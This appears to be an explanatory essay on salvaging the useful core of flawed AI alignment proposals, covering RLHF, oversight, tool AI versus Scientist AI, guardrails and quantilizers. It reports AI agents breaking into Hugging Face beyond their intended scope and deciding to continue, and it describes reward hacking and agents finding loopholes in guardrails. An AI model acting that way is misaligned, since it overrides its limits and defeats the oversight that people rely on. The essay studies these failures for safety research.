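# How to salvage the valuable part of a flawed AI alignment proposal

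## What it means to salvage an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An alignment proposal combines a scheme for building or training an AI system with an argument that the result will be safe or will do what people want. For example, "reward the system for answers that people like" is a scheme, and it becomes a proposal when someone adds reasons to expect that a system trained this way will behave well.

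Salvaging a flawed proposal means finding the part that is still valuable without the rest, called its core, and stating it so that other people can use it. This is a more modest aim than repairing the proposal so that it does what its designer promised. The core of a failed proposal may be a single true statement from the argument, or a training technique that turned out to be useful for something else.

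### Reward, human feedback and oversight

Many proposals concern agents, which are programs that choose actions, that learn from reward. A formula or a second program scores the results of the agent's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An agent can also score highly through behaviour the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, the robot can get more reward by tipping out the bin and picking up the same rubbish again.

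For tasks that nobody can score with a formula, such as answering a question well, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the system against those predictions. The predictions are a proxy for what people want, and strong optimization makes the two diverge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training against a proxy reward first raised performance on the standard the proxy stood for, then lowered it as optimization grew stronger. A system can also learn a goal that fits the reward during training but not in a new setting, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

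A system can know what its developers meant and still not comply. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. It concluded, "We should continue". Großmann quotes this from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

Human feedback also requires a person who can tell good work from bad. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervision becomes difficult when an agent produces work faster than anyone can check it, or works in a field the reviewer does not know. Someone who cannot program can still rate encryption software, but the rating will reflect how convincing the software looks, and training will then reward looking convincing.

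Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge the work of systems that know more or can do more than they do. The term's meaning has shifted, judging by the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Adding reviewers would help much more with a shortage of attention than with a shortage of ability. People also sometimes lack knowledge rather than brainpower. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts about the world that people haven't.

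An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent changes its surroundings. The designer subtracts this score from the agent's reward. This was meant to keep the damage small if the agent's goal was badly chosen, without anyone having to list every possible side effect in advance.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the promise was that the debaters would reduce a hard question to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle.

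Decomposition-based oversight splits a hard question into parts that a person or a weaker model can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, the best-known form, as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one. It was meant to let supervision keep pace with the system being supervised.

These promises are still mostly unfulfilled. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that debate and related techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

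### Why a failed whole leaves its parts undecided

Suppose that a proposal's argument rests on claims A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, which together imply that the system will be safe. Somebody then describes a situation in which a person follows the proposal and the outcome is bad. If the reasoning from claims to conclusion was valid, the claims cannot all be true:

¬(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ), which is the same as ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ.

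If a proposal that depends on five claims fails, it follows only that at least one of the claims is false. That leaves 31 possible combinations of true and false claims, and all five are false in only one of them.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point about experiments early in the twentieth century. He argued that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the propositions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his main example. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault tested this, and physicists took his result to show the reverse. Duhem replied that the experiment showed an error somewhere in the system of optics that Newton, Laplace and Biot had accepted, but not whether the error was in the particle theory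 itself or in some further assumption about how water and air act on the particles.

A claim in a flawed proposal isn't sound just because the proposal's failure didn't refute it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, and postulated a planet called Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. Anyone who wants to keep an unrefuted claim therefore needs separate grounds for it.

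Alignment researchers are somewhat better placed than Duhem's physicist, who learns from a failed prediction only that at least one assumption is wrong. A counterexample to an alignment proposal is usually a story in which the agent does one thing, the judge sees another, and harm follows, and researchers can often find the step where things went wrong. That step may still depend on two assumptions, and giving up either might prevent the harm, so researchers need a separate argument for which one to give up.

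### What can survive

The core of a proposal can be a claim, a mechanism, a measurement or a question. Human feedback can illustrate all four if we treat it as the ambitious proposal that a system trained on people's comparisons will do what people want. This fails as a general guarantee, for the reasons above.

People's comparisons carry usable information about what they want, and this one claim in the argument holds up. It is weaker than what the proposal needed, because choices are incomplete evidence of intentions and values, but a claim only has to be true to survive.

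A mechanism is a procedure that does something useful, whether or not it does what its inventor hoped. Other methods have reused parts of the procedure for training on human feedback. Direct preference optimization keeps the comparisons but drops the separate reward model. Constitutional AI keeps the idea of training on feedback but uses written principles to generate the feedback.

A measurement can remain useful after the proposal it came from is abandoned. For example, Gao and colleagues measured how the gap between a proxy score and the standard it stands in for changes with the strength of optimization. That relationship is useful to know for reward models in general, including ones not yet built. A measurement is worth salvaging if it tracks a quantity that matters to people who reject the original proposal.

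The core of a proposal can also be a question, such as how a person can reward work that they cannot check. Someone who has never heard of reward models can understand this question, and a good answer would be useful well beyond reward models. Questions are the easiest thing to salvage, because almost any failed proposal yields one if the wording is loose enough. A question should therefore count as a core only when people could recognise an answer to it.

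### Productive mistakes, and the replies

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, made the general case for valuing failed proposals. He would not bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but he still thought the field was making progress, because in his view research advances through ideas that people correct, adapt and often discard "except for a small bit", and rarely through a clearly correct insight. His title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama's conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

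One of Shimi's examples is Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's earth-centred system. Anyone who ranked the two on performance alone would have rejected the better idea. Shimi judges alignment research the same way. He disagreed with the constraints, the problem statement and every proposed solution in the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), but he valued the work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they could not.

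He also borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham. When Graham hears an idea for a company that sounds weak, he asks what great company it might be the first step towards. Someone following this advice would defend the path from the idea to something better, even if the idea itself is as bad as it looks.

Shimi chose his historical cases knowing how they ended, and readers pressed him on this when Conjecture also published the essay on a forum. One guessed that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage at the time too, and asked whether the ideas that succeeded had shared any quality that people could have recognised in advance. Shimi offers no such test in the essay. He comes closest when he remarks that the researchers he praises all understand the basic difficulties of alignment.

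A further and stronger reply is that the hopeless-looking ideas that succeeded in the past solved some important problem, whereas alignment needs ideas that solve alignment. This weakens some of Shimi's examples more than others. Heliocentrism succeeded at its original task, explaining the motions of the planets. But computer science, which he also cites, grew out of the dispute over the foundations of mathematics, and its success elsewhere did not give mathematicians the complete and consistent system that some of them had wanted. A salvaged idea may likewise prove useful without solving the original problem.

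Other readers objected that some problems have no solution, and that people should show this when it is true. For example, no formula in radicals solves the general fifth-degree equation, and the proof saves everyone from searching for one. These readers wanted at least a few researchers to attempt an impossibility proof for alignment. Another participant answered that nobody had such a proof against the approaches Shimi had listed, which was a fair reply in 2022.

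Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that, for systems able to run arbitrary programs, no procedure can decide whether they satisfy a given non-trivial alignment property on every input. He adds that such results concern the worst case, so restricted systems and narrow properties may still be decidable. These results are a reason to state any surviving claim together with its restrictions. Salvage may still be worthwhile despite them, and an impossibility proof can itself settle a question that a failed proposal left open. Shimi would probably agree, since he praises work that makes people explain why a problem is impossible.

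Later that month, another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, wrote *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022), in which he wanted researchers to say explicitly which part of their proposal addresses the hard part of the problem. Shimi objected that judging research this way would end many productive mistakes early. Ngo welcomed the objection and suggested that the disagreement might come from conflating two claims researchers make. Some claim an insight that could plausibly be big enough to solve alignment, while others say that they have very little traction on the problem and are pursuing the best direction they have. Ngo would have been content if his post had only led people to say when they meant the second. He was concerned about newcomers, who tend to idealize established researchers and can lose months to an approach whose central bet they would have rejected immediately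 had it been stated. Shimi shared this concern.

A counterexample refutes a claim to have a solution, but it has much less force against a claim to have the best available direction, which is tested by whether it yields anything. An author can therefore avoid refutation by announcing a solution and then, after meeting a counterexample, saying that it was only ever a direction.

How much the parts are worth depends on what sort of problem alignment is. Eric Drexler, replying to Ngo in the same thread, called it an engineering task. He wrote that spaceflight needed no special insight; engineers achieved it by improving and combining many components, and it would have been a mistake to ask which one solved the hard problem. If he is right, a stock of salvaged mechanisms is much of what the field needs. Nate Soares, surveying the field's proposals in July 2022, thought that most of them neglected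 one central difficulty, which is that a system's capabilities may suddenly generalise far more widely than its alignment does. On his view, researchers could collect good parts for years and still have nothing that addresses the danger. Neither position follows from the history of science, and a salvager should say which one a given core depends on.

### The order of work

Salvaging an alignment proposal begins with restating it in a form its supporters would recognise, or in a stronger one, because refuting a weak version leaves the strong version standing. The next step is to break the proposal into named assumptions before anyone attacks it, so that a successful attack shows which assumption fails. The attack works best as an exchange between a builder, who proposes, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. The builder revises the proposal to address the counterexamples and the breaker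 attacks the new version, usually several times. When revision stops helping, researchers recast what is left as a problem that someone unfamiliar with the original proposal could work on. Finally, they judge whether the core deserves further effort on its merits, or whether people are keeping it because of the years they have already spent on it.

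## Stating the proposal in its strongest form

People who try to be fair to a proposal often don't make clear which of three things they are doing. They may be reporting it accurately enough that its author would accept the report. They may be reading it charitably, which means choosing the most sensible interpretation the text allows. Or they may be steelmanning it, which means building a better argument for it than its author gave.

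### Reporting, interpreting and rebuilding

*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) describes the ideological Turing test as an attempt to present an opponent's view as persuasively as the opponent could. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Someone who can pass for an advocate of a view presumably understands it as an advocate does.

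Rapoport's rules, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, set out steps for doing this. The critic first restates the position so well that its holder wishes they had said it that way, then lists points of agreement and anything learned from it, and only then objects. The holder, rather than the critic, judges whether the restatement succeeds.

Charity and steelmanning can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a designer promises an "honest" AI system without specifying whether it will never say anything false or only never say what it believes to be false. A charitable reader assumes the second, which is much easier to defend. This is a guess about what the designer meant, and the designer can correct it. But if the designer clearly promised a system that never says anything false, a critic who defends the weaker promise is steelmanning. The weaker promise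 is then the critic's own idea, though it may well be the better one.

### The case against routine steelmanning

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) calls steelmanning a useful skill that people should leave out of most arguments. What someone believes is a factual question, and a critic who looks for the most creditable belief is no longer trying to answer it accurately. Swapping a mistaken belief for a better one also makes the mistake harder to notice and learn from. Bensinger criticizes "charity" more harshly because people use the word to mean finding someone's real view, improving on it, and being nice.

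He quotes two people who dislike having their arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), said that the supposedly stronger version is usually weaker than the original. This is easy to believe, because a critic fills gaps in an unfamiliar argument with their own assumptions, and the less familiar the argument is, the more of it they replace.

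Yudkowsky adds that later claims may depend on the exact argument for an earlier one. For example, a designer might say that a system won't lie to its users because it cannot model what they believe. A critic who finds this implausible might substitute a system trained never to lie. Both versions support the claim about lying, but the designer may go on to argue that a system that cannot model its users' beliefs cannot manipulate them either. The critic's version doesn't support that, since a system can manipulate people with true statements.

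Davis reversed Bensinger's title, with good reason. Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true should look for the best arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them. Addison's reason in *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) is more self-interested. Other people know things he doesn't, and he wants to take their good ideas. Salvaging a proposal also means taking its good ideas, so it needs steelmanning more than ordinary argument does. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning*, who teaches undergraduates to read charitably, could hardly recall ever using the distinction between steelmanning and the ideological Turing test to decide what to say next in a conversation. Someone writing a critique has more time and can do both on separate pages.

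### Strengthening the path

In his essay for Conjecture, Shimi borrows a question from Graham: "What Microsoft is this the Altair Basic of?" Altair Basic, a programming language for a hobbyist computer, was Microsoft's first product. Asking this avoids much of the trouble with steelmanning, because the critic strengthens only the path from the idea to what it could become and leaves the idea as its author stated it.

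Shimi does this with John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that different minds studying the same world will settle on similar concepts. Shimi doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, but he doesn't replace it with a safer claim. He points out that even if it is false and an AI system wouldn't use human concepts by default, Wentworth's work might suggest ways of making it do so.

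Graham admits that he sometimes cannot answer his own question. A critic should be ready to admit the same, because it is always possible to describe a path from an idea to success if the path is vague enough. A critic who does have an answer should name the next step and the part of the idea it uses.

### Keeping two versions

A critic can steelman a proposal without misreporting its author by writing the author's version and the strengthened version as separate documents. The first contains the scheme, the argument and the author's own caveats. The critic sends it to the author and corrects it until the author accepts it. If the author is unavailable, a current defender can check it, or the critic can compare it with the author's replies to earlier critics.

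The critic writes the strongest version only after that, as a separate document under the critic's own name. Each change has a note with the original wording, the replacement and the reason. It helps to distinguish clarifications from new assumptions, new mechanisms and weaker conclusions, because weakening the conclusion alone can make a proposal much easier to defend. The notes also show who is responsible for which claims when someone finds a counterexample.

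### Tool AI in 2012

In 2012 GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The institute wanted to work out how to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it pictured as a machine vastly more intelligent than people, goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that it had overlooked a safer option. An AGI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another. He compared two programs:

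- A tool (1) finds the action A that would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D, and (2) explains the result to the user, including A's likely consequences and the alternatives.
- An agent (1) finds the same action and (2) carries it out.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the first program to deceive anyone, since it has no instruction to bring A about. He thought most software already worked this way and AGI probably would too.

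A statement of the proposal that Karnofsky could accept has to include his qualifications. He called tools dangerous, though much less so than agents, and he was not highly confident that intelligence always separates into scoring options and acting on them. He also distinguished a tool, which would have no wishes, from an "Oracle", a question-answering AI that he had seen people describe either as an unfriendly agent trapped in a box or as one that wishes to be helpful. He answered the objection that scoring options requires gathering data, which is itself an action, by saying that the tool could recommend data collection and leave the decision to its users.

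Yudkowsky's reply called the proposal a "planning Oracle", a label Karnofsky had explicitly rejected. But Yudkowsky worked from Karnofsky's own sketch of the program, which was a faithful starting point. The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky answered that no program can check every action in a hard problem, so the tool would have to search selectively and perhaps invent new algorithms.

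Yudkowsky also thought that explaining the result was much harder than it sounded. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised. If a designer requires plans that people can understand, the program then chooses its output partly by its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

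If step 2 is a fixed printout, people cannot use it on the problems they would most want an AGI for. If the program instead optimizes the explanation, Karnofsky can no longer say that the program has no reason to mislead.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without human input, because getting it would be more trouble than it is worth. Karnofsky's examples came from the small part of software that people see.

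### A predictor trained to have no goals

The stronger version of tool AI replaces the planner with a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One component, the world model, generates theories that explain the data. The other component takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X. Training fits the system to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The training objective has a single best solution, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect.

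The system also has to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A language model trained to continue human text learns to produce what people would say, including their lies and their concern for self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead treat the text as evidence, and the truth of X as one possible cause of that text.

Bengio and colleagues compare their design to earlier AI oracles, the category from which Karnofsky wanted to keep tools separate. Treating it as a stronger form of tool AI is therefore a critic's reconstruction, and the changes need marking:

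| Karnofsky's tool | The stronger version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the action that would maximize a parameter | Estimates how probable a statement is | A search for effective actions can find harmful ones |
| Has no goals because nobody wrote an instruction to act | Has no goals because training never rewarded the effects of its answers | Developers now train AI systems and don't write out their steps |
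| Explains its result in a user-friendly way | Breaks its explanation into statements and gives each a probability | Explanations chosen for their effect can manipulate |
| Follows from normal software practice | Needs a new training method | Current methods imitate people or reward their approval |

In the last row, we give up a claim that Karnofsky cared about. If Scientist AI works, he was right that advising can be separated from acting, but wrong that developers would get the separation with almost no extra work. Following Graham, we would have left Karnofsky's two-step program alone and asked where it might lead. One answer is a guardrail, a separate predictor that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

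The design became more exact in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor by what happens after people use them, and this rules out even choosing the version whose forecasts did best in deployment. They call a predictor dangerous if its use, even behind a guardrail, would make a specified harm more likely than a set threshold allows. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

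P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many underestimates of risk that fit together, and C to be small because training contains no signal that favours such a pattern. The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on how convincing these two arguments are. The paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the stage that sorts claims from facts.

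### What the later version answers, and what it inherits

Yudkowsky had argued before 2012 that even a question-answering AI needs goals, because finding a good answer among all the possible ones takes powerful optimization. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues can reply, as Karnofsky could not, that the optimization happens during training and changes only the system's own parameters. They concede that a hidden optimizer might still form inside the network, but rely on the claim that dangerous ones are rare. Yudkowsky also complained that "just make suggestions" was English and not mathematics, which the 2026 paper largely addresses.

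The training method answers only half of the suicide example, because although it would not select the fatal prognosis for getting rid of the disease, a prediction can still come true because someone made it. Several incompatible predictions may each be accurate if announced. In the 2026 design, ordinary software around the predictor chooses among them by criteria that people can audit, so whoever writes the criteria controls the choice instead of the predictor.

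People also still cannot check difficult answers. According to the 2025 paper, some predictions will probably be hard to interpret fully, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

The most awkward problem Scientist AI inherits from Karnofsky's tool concerns planning, which was the tool's whole purpose. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without a reward. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and reporting what happened. The 2026 guarantee does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

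Some people had argued to Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to gain power. He replied that, even if they were right, the remedy was security measures to stop those developers. Bengio and colleagues offer their predictor as a guardrail for such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives it a similar supervisory role, such as forecasting the consequences of deploying a software patch that an agent proposes, and adds independent verification and operational controls. But an agent that struggles to reach its goal within the guardrail's limits will tend to find plans that the guardrail wrongly allows, and the 2025 paper lists such loopholes among the risks.

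## Finding the assumptions the argument depends on

A written proposal usually mixes its assumptions with background and technical detail. A critic can rewrite the argument as a numbered list that ends in a conclusion, then delete the assumptions one at a time. The argument depends on an assumption if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed makes a short example. Someone might argue for it like this:

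1. The predictor accurately estimates the harm that actions would do.
2. The guardrail blocks every action whose estimated harm is above a set limit.
3. The agent can affect the world only through actions that the guardrail checks.
4. The predictor is a neural network.
5. Therefore the agent will rarely do serious harm.

The argument still works if we delete the statement that the predictor is a neural network, because a predictor built some other way would do equally well. But it does need the guardrail to check everything, because the agent might otherwise do harm through a channel that nobody monitors.

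Writing the list also exposes gaps. A predictor can be accurate about most actions and still leave the loopholes that Bengio and colleagues warn of, so the conclusion follows only if the predictor is accurate about the actions this agent will propose. This claim is much stronger than the one in the list and harder to test.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable

Military planners use a similar test. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND had developed for the US Army. In this method, an assumption is "important" if negating it would significantly change the plan, and "vulnerable" if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing" in a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*.

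Dewar illustrates the difference between load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions with a dinner for two. The plan assumes that the guest is free that evening, and this assumption is load-bearing whoever the guest is. It could be very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but it is probably solid if the guest is the planner's spouse and the dinner is for their birthday.

Training on human feedback assumes that raters can read the answers and notice errors in them. The method depends on both assumptions, but only the second is at much risk of failing, and that risk grows as the systems improve. RAND's planners choose a time horizon before they ask which assumptions are vulnerable. An alignment researcher might do better to choose a level of capability, because an assumption that holds for this year's systems may fail for much stronger ones, whenever they arrive.

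The most useful assumptions to find are often the ones nobody wrote down. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft of Army doctrine, and eight of them were implicit. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have had serious problems if they weren't. The stated assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces mattered less by their test, because the Army could fight alone without changing its operations.

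One way to find the assumptions is to look for statements that reflect a choice and ask what would have to be true for that choice to be right. A plan to emphasize offensive operations reveals something about the planner's beliefs, but a plan to produce excellent soldiers reveals very little, because nobody plans to produce bad ones. Similarly, a designer who asks raters to compare two answers instead of scoring each one probably believes that people compare more reliably than they score, while a promise to use high-quality data reveals no such belief.

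The method then offers three kinds of response to a vulnerable assumption: signposts that warn of its failure, shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it. Planners find hedging actions by imagining that the assumption has already failed and asking what they would want to have kept, the same question that people salvaging a proposal ask, usually after the failure has happened.

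### Few assumptions, or spare ones

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, lists five properties of what he calls a robust plan in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*:

- The argument states its assumptions clearly.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- There are as few assumptions as possible.
- Each step of the reasoning is sound.
- The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

Simple arithmetic shows why he wants few assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

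0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

This 33% is the chance that the argument works. The system might still be safe for a reason outside the argument. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the individual assumptions, each of which still has an 80% chance of being true. If we learn that at least one of the five is false, the chance that any particular one is true falls only to (0.8 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 70%. An unlikely assumption could also be more valuable than a very likely one, because it could be a discovery, while the likely one may be too obvious to be worth keeping.

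A designer can also add spare arguments. Demski defines a plan's "safety margin" as the number of assumptions that can fail without compromising the case for safety. Suppose one argument for safety relies on assumptions A and B, a second on A and C, and a third on B and C. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so the safety margin is 1. A plan with a single argument that needs all its assumptions has a safety margin of 0.

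If A, B and C are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, there is about a 90% chance that at least two of them are true. An argument that needed all three would have only a 51% chance of working. The gain is smaller if the assumptions tend to fail together, as they might if they all depend on the system not deceiving its overseers. Demski also warns that researchers can inflate the margin by lowering their standards. A paper could claim a margin of 6 even though none of its arguments is convincing.

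A critic also needs to check that the argument covers everything people want from the proposal. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, put four questions to each of the eleven proposals he compared in 2020:

- **Outer alignment:** if the system really pursued the objective that developers used in training, would people be happy with the result?
- **Inner alignment:** will training actually produce a system that pursues that objective?
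- **Training competitiveness:** can developers train the system without falling far behind people who use other methods?
- **Performance competitiveness:** will the finished system do enough of what people want from advanced AI?

An argument that leaves one of these unanswered usually hides an assumption there.

### The quantilizer

Demski's example of good practice is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced. Taylor designed it as an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. Such an agent, set to make money on the stock market, might crash the market if its score didn't account for crashes. A quantilizer instead chooses at random among fairly good actions, favouring those a person would be likely to take.

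The design starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability γ(a). It could be a model of how people behave. We rank the actions by expected utility, which is the average score we expect from each, and keep the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. A q-quantilizer draws one of the actions we kept, in proportion to γ. Its probability of taking action a is therefore

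P(a) = γ(a)/q if we kept a, and P(a) = 0 if we did not.

If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best 1% of that distribution, and can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that its score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Since P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, the expected cost is

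Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function c, and Demski admires the design partly because it assumes so little about what a catastrophe would look like.

Suppose that an action drawn from the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million. If a catastrophe costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is just the probability of catastrophe. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, this is at most

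100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single important decision. But over 10,000 uses, the expected number of catastrophes can be as high as 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the uses are independent and each is as risky as the bound allows, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Ten thousand actions drawn from the base distribution would carry a risk of only about 1%.

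### Which assumption fails

We can write the case for using a quantilizer as a numbered argument:

1. *Base safety:* an action drawn from γ has a low expected cost.
2. *Capped selection:* the system really samples as described, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.
3. *Single use:* the total cost comes from one choice, made once.
4. *Usefulness:* the best q of the base distribution contains actions good enough for the task.
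5. Therefore the system does useful work at an acceptably low expected cost.

If we delete the usefulness assumption, the system may be worthless, but its risk is still low. If we delete capped selection, we have no bound on the risk. If we delete base safety, the bound still holds, but it only limits the risk to 100 times some unknown number. The full conclusion depends on all four assumptions, but safety depends only on the three other than usefulness.

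The assumption of single use is the most vulnerable, because hardly anyone would build an AI system to make only one choice. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Risk accumulates with each choice, but a worse problem is that choices can cause harm in combination. Suppose three steps in a row would together disable a safety system, and people take each step independently with probability 1/100, so they take all three one time in a million. If these steps score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately will take each with probability 0.01/0.01 = 1 and is certain to disable the safety system. If it chose once among complete three-step plans, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

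In general, n separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)ⁿ. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policies. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in a series of steps.) But it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which is false for the three steps.

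Base safety is also less secure than it looks. Ordinary actions may have large hidden effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out. If half of people's actions each do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half each do 1,000 units of hidden harm, the average effect is zero and their behaviour seems safe. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. The inequality still holds because c counts only the harm, but the average of c across people's actions is 500 units, not zero.

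In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey works out when a quantilizer is the right choice. If actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, though the best setting is sometimes q = 1, which is imitation. If hidden losses have a known limit, a designer may do better by picking the highest-scoring action. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey thought fully general, autonomous work belonged in this last group. He left it to experiments to show whether any important task suited a quantilizer.

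### What survives of the quantilizer

The inequality still holds, since it is a theorem. So does a second result of Taylor's, which has probably held up better than the design. Suppose we know only that the hidden cost is small on average under the base distribution. If a policy (a rule for choosing actions) gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the policy's expected cost would then exceed 1/q times the base cost. Any policy that guarantees the bound must therefore cap every action at 1/q times its base probability. The most useful such policy gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

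A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem the important part of the work, more than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy. I think the commenter is right, because the theorem shows that anyone who wants a better guarantee must learn more about the cost. For instance, they could show that costs add up across decisions, or that some kinds of action are harmless.

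LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design itself as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. The bound partly answers Hubinger's question about outer alignment, because it limits the damage from a badly chosen objective. It does not address inner alignment, because the argument does not explain how training would produce a system that samples in this way. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, someone proposing a different kind of cautious AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

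### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers already use a looser version of the idea. When they train a language model on human feedback, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one has become. A quantilizer makes every action it takes 1/q times as likely, so with q = 0.01 the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. But a limit on the average still lets a few actions become vastly more likely, so a policy can break the quantilizer's cap with a much smaller divergence. If it raises a one-in-a-million action to a probability of 10% and leaves the relative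 odds of everything else alone, the divergence is only about 1.06.

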